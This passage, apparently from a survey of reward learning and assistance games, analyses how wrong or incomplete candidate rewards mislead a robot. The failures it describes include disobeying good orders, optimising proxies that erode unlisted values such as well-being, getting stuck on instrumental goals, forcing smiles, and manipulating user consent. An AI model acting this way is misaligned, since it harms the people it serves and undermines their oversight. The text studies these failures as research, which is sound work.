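Now the robot has to carry the cup itself in a new scene with two paths. The first, like C, is far from her body and near the laptop. The second, D, is near her body and far from the laptop. The robot is almost certain that she wants it to avoid the laptop, so it takes D, and her reward is 0. Had it believed "stay near the laptop", which predicted her behaviour much worse, it would have taken the first path and her reward would have been 1.

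The robot goes wrong because, in the scene where it watched her, the only path far from the laptop was also far from her body. Her dislike of A therefore looked like a dislike of the laptop. More observations of the same scene make the robot more confident in this wrong explanation.

A third candidate, under which she doesn't care about the laptop, would fit better than the other two, with a divergence of 0.213. If the robot could fit any weight on distance from the laptop, it would choose about 0.28, a mild preference for avoiding it. But it would still take D in the new scene, because nothing in its reward penalizes passing near her body.

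Changing the scene helps more. If the person can also take D while the robot watches, she chooses a path far from the laptop exactly half the time, and the original two candidates have equal divergences. Each observation then moves the log odds by 2 in either direction with equal probability, so the posterior never settles. After 100 observations, there is about a three in four chance that the odds are nearly 3,000 to 1 or higher, but which candidate they favour is random. Kleijn and van der Vaart regard exact ties as somewhat artificial, although a short list of opposed candidates easily produces them. If the set included the "doesn't care" candidate, the robot would correctly learn that the laptop is irrelevant, but it would still know nothing about her body.

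Which candidate comes nearest therefore depends on the choices the assistant sees, and its actions influence those choices. This breaks the assumption that the choices are independent draws from one distribution. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study an agent who acts, observes the consequence and updates a possibly misspecified model in every period. They note that such an agent's actions do not always converge, so an assistant with the wrong candidates may not settle on one mistake.

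### Missing and superfluous features

In the three-path example, the robot mistakes a preference about the body for one about the laptop. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that omitting a feature also does damage without this confusion, using simulations where the features were independent of one another.

In Milli and colleagues' model, a person orders the robot to take an action. The robot estimates her reward weights from all her orders so far, then takes the action that is best under that estimate, whether or not she ordered it. The person sometimes gives a bad order, so a robot that estimates her weights well can do better by disobeying. The *autonomy advantage* is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with one that always obeys. If the model is correct, the best robot's advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever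 the person is imperfect.

Each simulated round offered ten actions with ten features each. The researchers drew the features and the person's weights at random from standard normal distributions, and set her β to 0.5 (they write the inverse, 2). The robot used the weights that made her past orders most likely. They then gave it too few features or too many:

| The robot's features | Autonomy advantage | Obedience |
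| --- | --- | --- |
| correct | positive, rising to the maximum possible | falls until the robot follows only the best orders |
| some superfluous | positive, rising to the same maximum | higher than with the correct features |
| some missing | can be negative | lower than it should be |

Superfluous features do little lasting harm because the larger set of weightings still includes the true one, which gives zero weight to the features that don't matter. The robot gradually learns those zeros. When features are missing, the robot can't represent part of the reason for each order, so it treats that part as error and overrides good orders.

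Suppose the person cares equally about all ten features, but the robot's model includes only five. Since the features are independent, the robot can still learn the right relative weights for those five. The action it then rates best earns on average √(5/10), or 71 per cent, of what the best action overall would earn. If following her orders would earn more than that, she is better off with a robot that simply obeys.

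Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. Their evidence supports this only if the added features are independent of the rest and include the one that would otherwise be missing.

Such a robot can follow an order only if at least one candidate reward makes the ordered action the best one. For example, a heater might have settings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and candidate rewards that are a weight times the temperature. A positive weight makes 30 the best setting and a negative weight makes 10 the best, but no weight makes 20 better than both. If the person orders 20 every day, the heater infers that the weight is zero and she doesn't care about the temperature, because with any other weight she would be expected to order one of the extremes more often.

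Milli and colleagues also simulated a way for a robot to detect missing features. If a robot has the right features and fits its weights to a single order alone, the resulting estimate should nearly always lead it to obey that order. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking how often the estimate from each one would have led it to comply. If the proportion was too low, it stayed obedient. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

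### Optimising a reward that omits an attribute

The robot with five of the ten features forgoes some reward because it ignores the other five. It doesn't make those five worse, since they are independent of the features it pursues. The loss can be far larger when the things a person wants compete for the same resources.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes. The person wants more of every attribute, so her utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each one. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are feasible. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so raising one uses up resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy utility that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, but it includes fewer than L. The robot changes the world step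 by step, raising the proxy as close to its highest feasible value as it can.

Their main theorem requires the set of feasible states with utility of at least u to be *compact* (closed and bounded) for every level u. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level u, however low, the robot eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so if the condition fails, this result is false for some incomplete proxy.

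An example with two attributes shows how this happens. Let the person's utility be x + y, let the constraint be eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and let the world start at x = y = 0. The proxy includes only x. Lowering y to −5 lets x rise to 0.690, and the person's utility falls to −4.31. Lowering y to −10 lets x rise by another 0.003, and her utility falls to −9.31. The robot keeps making such trades until y reaches its floor, because any increase in x improves the proxy.

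Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are hard to measure. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. A designer who looked only at the early results would think the proxy was working.

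The loss in this version is modest because negative values also have positive squares, so pushing well-being below zero would free no resources. The loss in the theorem is unbounded only if making an omitted attribute worse always frees resources for the proxy, the robot optimises without limit, and nobody steps in.

The theorem concerns a single proxy, but it also applies to many sets of candidates. If every candidate is continuous, strictly increasing and omits well-being, their average under any posterior has the same properties, so a robot that maximises expected reward is still optimising an incomplete proxy. Its uncertainty about how to weigh revenue against engagement does not protect well-being.

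### Means mistaken for ends

A candidate set can also fail when every reward in it is slightly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that in some environments even a very small error in the reward is disastrous.

One kind of error confuses a person's *terminal goals*, which she wants for their own sake, with her *instrumental goals*, which she pursues as a means to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables for the first person and look for healthier ice cream for the second.

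In their model, the *value* of a state is the total reward that a person can expect from it onwards, measured relative to the long-run average. An instrumental goal has a high value but little or no reward of its own. The inferred reward is a blend:

inferred reward = (1 − m) × true reward + m × value

where m is the degree of mixing, from 0 to 1. Adding a constant or rescaling makes no difference.

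The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward M. In each state, the agent can try to move on or stay. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. At the instrumental goal, it can stay indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state.

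When M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over these 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. This matches the general formula for the best possible average, ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) derive in an extended version of their paper.

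Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. If m is 0.13, the inferred reward is about 1.31 at the instrumental goal and 19.9 at the terminal goal. Going round the cycle earns an inferred 1.24 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.31. The agent therefore stays there for good, and the person receives −1 per step, the worst result any policy could produce. If m were 0.10, the agent would still go round the cycle, and she would receive 1.12 per step.

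The threshold falls as the terminal goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach again. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, mixing of about 0.2 per cent is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to an average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough.

Such a blend can arise when a system learns from people's choices. In a common method, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, and the system assumes that they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider where each stretch leads. If they judge by the reward plus the value of the final state, and every comparison is between single steps from the same starting state, the method learns the value function, up to a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this leads to the worst outcome whenever M exceeds about 1.08. Longer stretches produce a mixture of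 reward and value. The error is in the human model, since the method could have represented the true reward, but it affects the robot's behaviour in the same way as acting on a wrong candidate.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to slight mixing: high-reward states are hard to visit often, and some high-value states are easy to revisit but have a reward far below the average. They find both in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose inferred reward gives credit for short periods of abstaining from a compulsion. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist may keep prompting short abstentions and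 never build up to the long ones that would cure her.

The proofs that mixing reward and value leads to the worst outcome cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact blend of the two. How often the problem arises in practice is unknown. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), present a possible remedy, a choice model that learns reward and value as separate quantities.

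### When misspecification is harmless

Whether an error in the inferred reward is slight depends on what it is compared with. In the case with M = 1,000, mixing of 0.2 per cent adds about 2 to the inferred reward of the instrumental goal. That is tiny next to 1,000, but it is twice what the best policy earns per step, which is the better comparison. Suppose that, after any rescaling or shift by a constant, the inferred reward is within δ of the true reward in every state. The average reward of any policy then differs by at most δ between the two functions, so the best policy under the inferred reward earns at most 2δ less true reward per step than the truly best policy. If 2δ is small compared with what the person stands to gain, the true reward can be missing from the candidates without much harm.

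Berk's result supplies no such δ, because a candidate can predict choices well in the observed scenes and be far off elsewhere. This matters less if the robot acts only in the scenes it has observed. In the three-path kitchen, a robot that believes "avoid the laptop" takes B, one of the two best paths for the person. It keeps serving her well as long as staying far from the laptop also keeps it far from her body.

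Some errors cannot change the robot's choices. One is rescaling the reward, which is also why a wrong β does not affect the robot that Milli and colleagues simulated. Another is potential shaping, in which the robot adds the *change* in value at each step to the true reward. These additions cancel over a long path, so staying at the instrumental goal earns nothing extra. If the robot instead mixes means and ends by adding the value itself, it collects the addition again at every step it stays there.

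A model can also be wrong in one respect and still give the right answer in another. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that in regression, where a statistician estimates a curve from noisy measurements, wrongly assuming that the noise is normally distributed still leads to the right curve under certain conditions. The equivalent for an assistant would be a set of candidate rewards that misdescribes parts of the person's reward but still ranks the available actions correctly.

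Whether an error in a reward matters is partly an empirical question. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested this by training agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments and scoring the agents by the true reward. It sorts the faults into three types: giving the right considerations the wrong weights, measuring a consideration by the wrong quantity, and measuring it over too small an area. Learning the weights from a person would fix only the first type. The other two would remain unless the candidate rewards included the right quantity measured over the right area.

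An incomplete reward can be safe to optimise if the robot does not change the attributes the reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that if every omitted attribute keeps its starting value, a proxy that matches the person's utility at those values rises and falls exactly with that utility. But it is hard to build a robot that avoids affecting the many things nobody has listed for it.

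Their other remedy is to optimise a little at a time. The person picks the attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resources, and the robot improves those without waste. Her utility is certain to rise while the state stays close enough to the starting point. She then picks again, and the gains continue until the attributes in the proxy matter no more than the next most important one. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how often she can intervene. If she can also have it hold the omitted attributes fixed, and each time chooses the attributes that matter most and least, the process converges to the best feasible state. These guarantees require that her utility is smooth with diminishing returns, and that she can name whichever attribute has become important. A robot with a fixed list of features can follow her choice only if that attribute is already on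 the list.

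## Why the set of candidate rewards is hard to write down

A robot can go wrong because every candidate reward omits something, and designers face five obstacles in adding what is missing before the robot starts work. First, designers overlook features. Second, the things people care about belong to their own picture of the world, which a robot may not share. Third, the usual mathematical form of a reward function cannot express some ordinary wishes. These three obstacles make it hard to get the right members into the candidate set Θ. Fourth, a very broad Θ requires more evidence and computation, and it makes the weights, the prior probabilities that the designer gives to its members, matter more. Fifth, a person may have no fixed true reward, in which case no choice of members or probabilities would be correct.

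### Features nobody listed

Hadfield-Menell's example of a missing feature was Facebook, which measured engagement but not regret. A simplified example shows how easily a designer could miss regret. Suppose 95 of every 100 posts are ordinary and five are infuriating. People spend two minutes on each ordinary post and are glad they did, but spend three minutes on each infuriating one and regret it. Regretted minutes make up only 7 per cent of the total, so a designer who studies this feed has little reason to list regret as a feature. She gives the system candidate rewards that depend on time spent, and it learns to show infuriating posts. Once these fill the feed, people spend 46 per cent more time per post and regret all of it, but she sees the change as a success because she measures only time.

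Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that designers are bound to run into unintended consequences of this sort, and that it takes them a long time to discover these consequences and then a long time to build a measurement of them into the system. In his view, more thought beforehand would catch only some omissions, because specifying a system means specifying what it should do after every observation it could receive, and nobody can consider all of those. He said he could not imagine truly strange situations without experiencing them or having an analogy to draw on.

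Companies do repair such omissions. Hadfield-Menell says a paper he co-authored on recommender systems gathers public information about companies' attempts to serve goals their systems had neglected. A missing feature is therefore often added late, and the harm depends on what the system does before someone notices the omission. A company can correct a bad feed after a year, but it may not be able to undo what a more powerful system has done in that time. Hadfield-Menell suggested that the less information a system has about people's goals, the more designers should restrain its behaviour, for instance by limiting how quickly it changes the world.

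### Values that refer to a person's own picture of the world

Listing a feature helps only if the designer can define it in terms the robot can compute. In his essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth explains why a person may be unable to do this even when she knows exactly what she cares about.

A *latent variable* is a quantity that someone infers instead of observing. A person infers from the light reaching her eyes that there are trees, cars and other people, and that some of the people are happy. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly functions of such inferred variables, and that they concern how the world actually is. For example, a person wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy to her.

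A reward that depends only on sensor readings cannot express a person's wish for her neighbour to be happy. Suppose that a genuine smile, which shows that he is happy, is worth 1 to her and a forced smile is worth 0, and that nine in ten of his smiles are genuine. The robot's candidate rewards depend only on what its camera records, and both kinds of smile look the same on camera. Every candidate must therefore give them the same number, and the most accurate candidate gives each smile 0.9. If the robot then discovers that it can make the neighbour smile by standing over him until he does, it gets 0.9 for each forced smile, though these are worth nothing to her.

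Asking the person what she wants doesn't fully solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows her pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of these worlds there is a genocide in a distant country, but she notices it only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want such killings kept out of the news. It could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank those, but she can't predict all their effects, and she may lack the concepts to understand some of them, as a premodern person would if asked about genetic engineering.

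A reward over complete physical states avoids the camera's ambiguity, since a happy neighbour presumably differs physically from an unhappy one. But the designer would have to define which arrangements of matter count as happiness, and people valued happiness long before they knew modern physics. Some concepts have no such definition. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts, nothing in the physical world corresponds to the variable her values refer to. As Wentworth describes, a robot that adopts her model of the world will predict badly wherever she is mistaken, while a robot that uses a better model may have no variable for what she cares about.

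People's behaviour can't reveal everything they value, because they care about things their choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. A machine therefore has to predict the rest of their values from the limited sample their actions show, which De Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

The difficulty can also arise after the robot has started work, when it improves its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers a machine that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine changes to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. De Blanc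 calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the model an agent uses to describe its environment. Programmers could avoid the crisis by rewarding the machine for its sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the environment, and a machine rewarded for a signal that represents those changes may manipulate the signal.

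He proposes translating the goal instead. A translation φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and the utility of a new state is the expected utility under that distribution. He chooses φ and a reverse translation so that each model simulates the other's transitions and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then finds that the corridor has five. The best translation from ten runs of his program matches the ends with the ends and splits the new middle location about equally between the old second and third ones. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four locations, the same translation would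 give the fourth of the five a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. That may be sensible, but the original goal doesn't determine whether it is right.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. Wentworth offers a more general reason for hope. The concept of a tree describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even a machine with a very different model would benefit from recognising it, because examining one tree reveals something about others. Many of the variables people care about may be like this. A designer could then point to them without first reducing them to physics, but she would still need a way to tell which concepts correspond to something in the world and which, like ghosts, do not.

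### What a standard reward function cannot express

Even with the right variables, the form of a reward function limits what it can represent. In the standard assistance game, the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is *Markov*, meaning it depends on the current state and actions but not on what happened before. It is also a *scalar*, or single number.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. A household robot faces the same task if it serves coffee or tea at breakfast and again at lunch, and the person wants one of each every day, in either order. The state records only which meal it is, so a Markov reward consists of four numbers: b_C and b_T for coffee and tea at breakfast, and l_C and l_T for coffee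 and tea at lunch.

| Daily plan | Does she want it? | Reward per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| coffee, then tea | yes | b_C + l_T |
| tea, then coffee | yes | b_T + l_C |
| coffee twice | no | b_C + l_C |
| tea twice | no | b_T + l_T |

The rewards of the two plans she wants add up to b_C + b_T + l_C + l_T, and so do the rewards of the two plans she doesn't want. So no choice of the four numbers can make both plans she wants score higher than both plans she doesn't. Discounting multiplies the lunch terms by γ, but the two sums are still equal. If all of a robot's candidate rewards have this form, it can't represent her wish, however long it observes her.

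Abel and colleagues also give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. To find out whether such cases are rare, they drew random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the tasks, and the proportion they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

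"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. Using it requires describing the environment and listing the acceptable policies, and the designer of an assistant usually can't do either. The paper also shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters for a robot that learns in one kitchen and acts in another.

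Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three broader classes of wishes that scalar Markov rewards mostly can't express.

*Multi-objective* tasks combine several rewards into one ranking of plans. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if it amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose a robot helps two flatmates, and each hour of help is worth one unit to whoever receives it. The flatmates want the worse-off of the two to do as well as possible, so the robot should split its time evenly. Equal weights score every division of the time the same, and unequal weights favor giving all of it to one flatmate, so no weights make the even split better than every other plan. The same theorem rules out strict priorities, such as using speed only to break ties between equally safe plans.

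In *risk-sensitive* tasks, uncertainty counts against an option. Someone may prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such a person with a utility function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root of the total reward. If she has two successes worth 4 each, the first adds 2 to her utility and the second only 0.83. A Markov reward must count both successes equally unless the state records that one has already happened. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a discount factor of at least one half, if two Markov rewards rank all possible courses of events the same way, the totals of one are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Taking the square root of the totals keeps their ranking but does not fit this form, so no Markov reward can have those square roots as its totals.

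*Modal* tasks concern what could happen. For example, a person might tell a robot never to put anything where she couldn't get it back. Whether the robot may use a shelf depends on what is possible in her kitchen, such as whether she has a stool to stand on. For any one kitchen, a designer could list the forbidden places and write an ordinary reward, but no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in all kitchens unless the instruction is trivial. Skalse and Abate note that research on avoiding side effects often uses such instructions to protect against errors in the reward, so restricting the candidates to ordinary rewards excludes some instructions that would make a robot safer.

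How serious these results are depends on what the reward has to do. Skalse and Abate require it to rank all policies correctly, because in complex environments a robot rarely finds the best policy and has to choose well among imperfect ones. If the reward only had to make one given policy optimal, a Markov reward would exist for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Coffee followed by tea is such a policy, so a designer could reward it. The reward would not capture her employer's indifference about the order, but this would do no harm unless the coffee ran out at breakfast.

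The drinks task becomes easy if the robot remembers breakfast. The reward at lunch can then be 1 if the drink differs from the earlier one and 0 if it doesn't. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far this remedy extends. They start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory. A person's preferences must compare every pair of options (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). Mixing both options with the same third option must not change her preference between them (independence), and some mixture of the best and worst of three options must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). Preferences over histories that satisfy these axioms have a utility function u, and the reward for a step t after a history h can be the amount of utility that the step adds:

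r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

This reward depends on the entire history, so a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute it. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step, so it can never reverse the preference. The coffee drinker violates this axiom because she prefers tea at lunch after coffee at breakfast, and coffee at lunch after tea at breakfast, yet her preferences are reasonable. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse also warns that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not show that Markov rewards can express every reasonable preference.

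A robot often needs only a little memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes *reward machines*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues developed. A reward machine is a small automaton that reads labels for events, such as "coffee" or "tea", updates its internal state and issues rewards. Its state holds enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms can use it. The original version issues fixed numbers, such as 1 for delivering gold and 1.1 for platinum, so it can't represent fluctuating prices. The stochastic version draws rewards from probability distributions.

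The labels bring back the problem of missing features, because someone has to write the function that labels events. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that without a suitable labelling function, a reward machine can't represent tasks that an ordinary Markov reward can. The paper proposes a version that needs no separate labelling function. Other algorithms handle particular multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks directly, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. So the limits of Markov rewards are a reason to choose a richer form for the candidates, but they don't show that no machine could handle the wishes. Most reward-learning methods still fit a scalar Markov reward, however.

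### The price of a broad set

A designer who fears leaving something out may want to include every feature and every form of reward, but this can make the reward harder to learn. For example, *FORM* (2025) notes that learning a reward machine from data quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states in the machine, or of events it can refer to, increases.

Ordinary features have the same problem. If each weight can take ten values, three features give 1,000 candidates and ten features give 10 billion. The number of observations needed to pick out the true reward grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates if the robot starts with a uniform prior and each observation favours the true reward over every rival to the same degree. The robot then needs only about three times as many observations for 10 billion candidates as for 1,000. Computation is therefore often the tighter limit,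 provided that the observations distinguish between the candidates.

A broad set of candidates can also limit what the robot learns from its observations. In the example of the two paths, the robot started at even odds, and one detour around the laptop in the kitchen raised the probability that the person wanted to protect it to 77 per cent. Suppose the person has a second laptop in the study. If every candidate gives both laptops the same weight, the robot is also 77 per cent confident that she wants to protect the second one. If the designer allows each laptop its own weight, and makes the two weights independent under the prior, the robot remains at 50 per cent for the study however many detours it sees in the kitchen. The broader set includes rewards that value only one laptop, and the robot needs separate evidence to rule these out. The designer can avoid this by making the weights correlated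 in the prior, so what the robot learns about one room from another depends on the prior the designer chose.

She might try to stay neutral by giving every candidate the same probability, but when the candidates form a continuum, what counts as "the same" depends on how she describes them. Suppose the reward of a path is −(effort) − w × (crossings of the laptop's zone), where w lies between 0.1 and 10. The direct path takes one unit of effort and crosses the zone once, while the detour takes two units and doesn't cross it, so the detour is better for the person if w is greater than 1.

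A second engineer describes the same people by e = 1/w, the importance of effort relative to the laptop, which also lies between 0.1 and 10. If he makes e uniform, its density is 1/9.9, and the change-of-variable rule gives the density of w:

p(w) = p(e) × |de/dw| = 1/(9.9 × w²)

This density is 10,000 times as high at w = 0.1 as at w = 10. A uniform prior on e is thus very far from uniform on w, although both priors have exactly the same support:

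| Quantity with a uniform prior | Probability that the detour is better | Average w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w | 91% | 5.05 |
| logarithm of w | 50% | 2.15 |
| e = 1/w | 9% | 0.47 |

A robot that acts on the average of its candidate rewards takes the detour if the first engineer programmed it and the direct path if the second did.

The robot's choice still depends on the units under the uniform prior on the logarithm, even though that prior treats w and 1/w symmetrically. With effort fixed at a penalty of 1 per unit, crossing the zone has an average penalty of 2.15. The robot takes the detour because its penalty is 2, compared with an average of 3.15 for the direct path. Dividing each candidate by its own w doesn't change what a person with that reward would prefer, but crossing now has a penalty of 1 under every candidate, and a unit of effort has an average penalty of 2.15. The average penalty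 is still 3.15 for the direct path but rises to 4.30 for the detour, so the robot goes straight past the laptop. The designer must therefore decide how to scale the candidates against one another as well as how probable each one is. If β were known, the robot could infer the scale from the person's mistakes, but only after observing some.

A *simplicity prior* seems less arbitrary. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the probability. But that length depends on the language used for the description. Suppose one programming language has a built-in term for the laptop's zone but needs 15 extra bits to define distance from a person's body, while another has a built-in term for that distance but needs 15 extra bits to define the laptop's zone. The prior then favors "avoid the laptop" over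 "avoid her body" by about 33,000 to 1 in the first language, and favors "avoid her body" by the same odds in the second.

The standard defence is that a program of fixed length can translate one general-purpose language into another, so the choice of language changes each description length by no more than a constant. Evidence can therefore outweigh the effect of that choice, even here, where the two sets of odds differ by a factor of about a billion. But the effect remains for features that behaviour gives no evidence about, such as lava when the map has none.

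*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, proposes a Gaussian-process prior that covers a broad range of utilities without a list of features. In a simple demonstration, each option is a number between 1 and 9, and the person's utility is an unknown curve over that range. The robot learns about the curve from comparisons, such as that she prefers 6.5 to 3.5. After 30 comparisons, the robot's average estimate ranks the options in the same order as the true curve. The two curves still differ, because comparisons reveal only the ranking and many curves produce the same one.

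The designer still has to encode the options as numbers, and the kernel computes similarity from those numbers. A common kernel makes the correlation between the values of two options exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between them and ℓ is a length that the designer chooses. If she encodes each option by its number and sets ℓ to 1, options 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.61, and so do options 8 and 9. If she instead encodes each option by the square of its number and sets ℓ to 5, the correlation is 0.84 for the first pair and 0.003 for the second. The robot would then apply what it learned about option 1 to option 2, but learn almost nothing about option 9 from option 8. In real applications, the encoding consists of many numbers for the possible situations and outcomes, so a designer will find it hard to check what she has assumed.

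The state of the world may provide some information about the prior. Hadfield-Menell mentioned on AXRP a paper in which Rohin Shah assumed that people had already arranged the world to suit them by the time the robot was switched on. If cups stand well away from the laptop when the robot arrives, the robot has some evidence about what the laptop's owner wants before it sees her do anything. Hadfield-Menell thought it would take at least a couple of doctoral theses to work out, from the pressures that shape people, which rewards to expect. Such work would improve the probabilities assigned to the candidate rewards, but it could not add rewards that the designer had left out of the set.

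### Whether there is a true reward to find

So far the person has had a true reward, and the difficulty was to include it in Θ. Several objections deny this.

One reason the set of candidate rewards is hard to write down is that people can't always compare their options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that any preference captured by a Markov reward must be complete, meaning that for every pair of experiences, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. The paper draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values that may have no common measure. For example, there may be no common measure for the value of a walk on the beach and the value of breakfast.

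Finding two options incomparable differs from finding them equally good. In an example from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a person has two utilities in mind. Option P scores 9.10 on one and 8.88 on the other, while option Q scores 9.47 and 3.05. Neither is better on both, so she can't choose between them. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to Q would make her prefer it. But if Q rises to 9.57 and 3.15, she still can't choose, because P remains far better on the second utility. No single reward function represents this pattern, because if P and Q have the same reward, the improved Q must have a higher one.

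Many systems learn from people who must pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational, since she may pick P today and Q tomorrow. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, picking each option equally often implies that their rewards are equal, so the robot would wrongly infer that she is indifferent. Benavoli and colleagues instead let people decline to choose and have the robot learn several utilities. In a simulation with 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovered both utilities, up to changes that don't affect the choices.

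Spizzirri objects in *The Specification Trap* that this only postpones the problem, because the robot eventually has to act. A content moderation system can keep freedom of expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy as separate values, but it must either remove a post or leave it up. To decide, it can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time, though asking isn't practical at scale.

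This objection is weaker than it seems. A robot that uses separate utilities can still rule out every option that is worse than another on all of them, and that may be most options. If the person has no ranking of the remaining options, an arbitrary choice among them need not be a mistake by her own standards. The robot can also save its questions for cases where a lot is at stake. Whether values are incommensurable is itself disputed. If they are, designers should use candidate rewards made up of several numbers instead of one, and accept that some decisions will have no uniquely correct answer.

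People may also construct their preferences as they choose. Someone who has never thought about what colour to paint her kitchen may form a preference only when a robot shows her samples, and may form a different one if it shows them in another order. Two robots could then question her carefully, reach different conclusions and both be right, because she had no θ beforehand for either robot's prior to include.

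Over time, an assistant can change what people want, and even the concepts they use to think about what they want. Spizzirri imagines users who come to trust an assistant so much that they agree to actions they would otherwise have refused. If the assistant's reward for obtaining consent was written when consent meant explicit approval, it would still earn that reward. In his view, the danger comes from specifications that are no longer revised. An assistance game only partly avoids this danger. The assistant keeps updating its posterior over the candidate rewards, but it can't learn that people value consent differently when it is manipulated if every candidate in Θ rewards both kinds equally.

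Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that whether θ stays fixed depends on what it stands for. If it describes how someone feels from day to day, it doesn't stay fixed. But θ can instead stand for a welfare function of the kind moral philosophers discuss, a lasting standard of what people would really want the system to do. Suppose someone wants tea on half of all mornings and coffee on the others. A robot that looks for a fixed taste in drinks will conclude that she is indifferent and will often bring the wrong one. If θ instead rewards bringing whichever drink she wants that morning, it can stay the same for years, and her mood becomes part of the state the robot has to infer.

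This reply preserves the assumption that the reward is fixed, but it makes the reward harder to infer. Hadfield-Menell conceded that the link between a welfare function and behaviour might be incredibly complicated. When a person lights a cigarette every evening, her behaviour is good evidence that she wants one, if θ stands for a habit or a mood. But if θ stands for her welfare, the behaviour may be evidence of addiction, and the robot needs a theory of when people act against their own good before it can learn anything from watching her.

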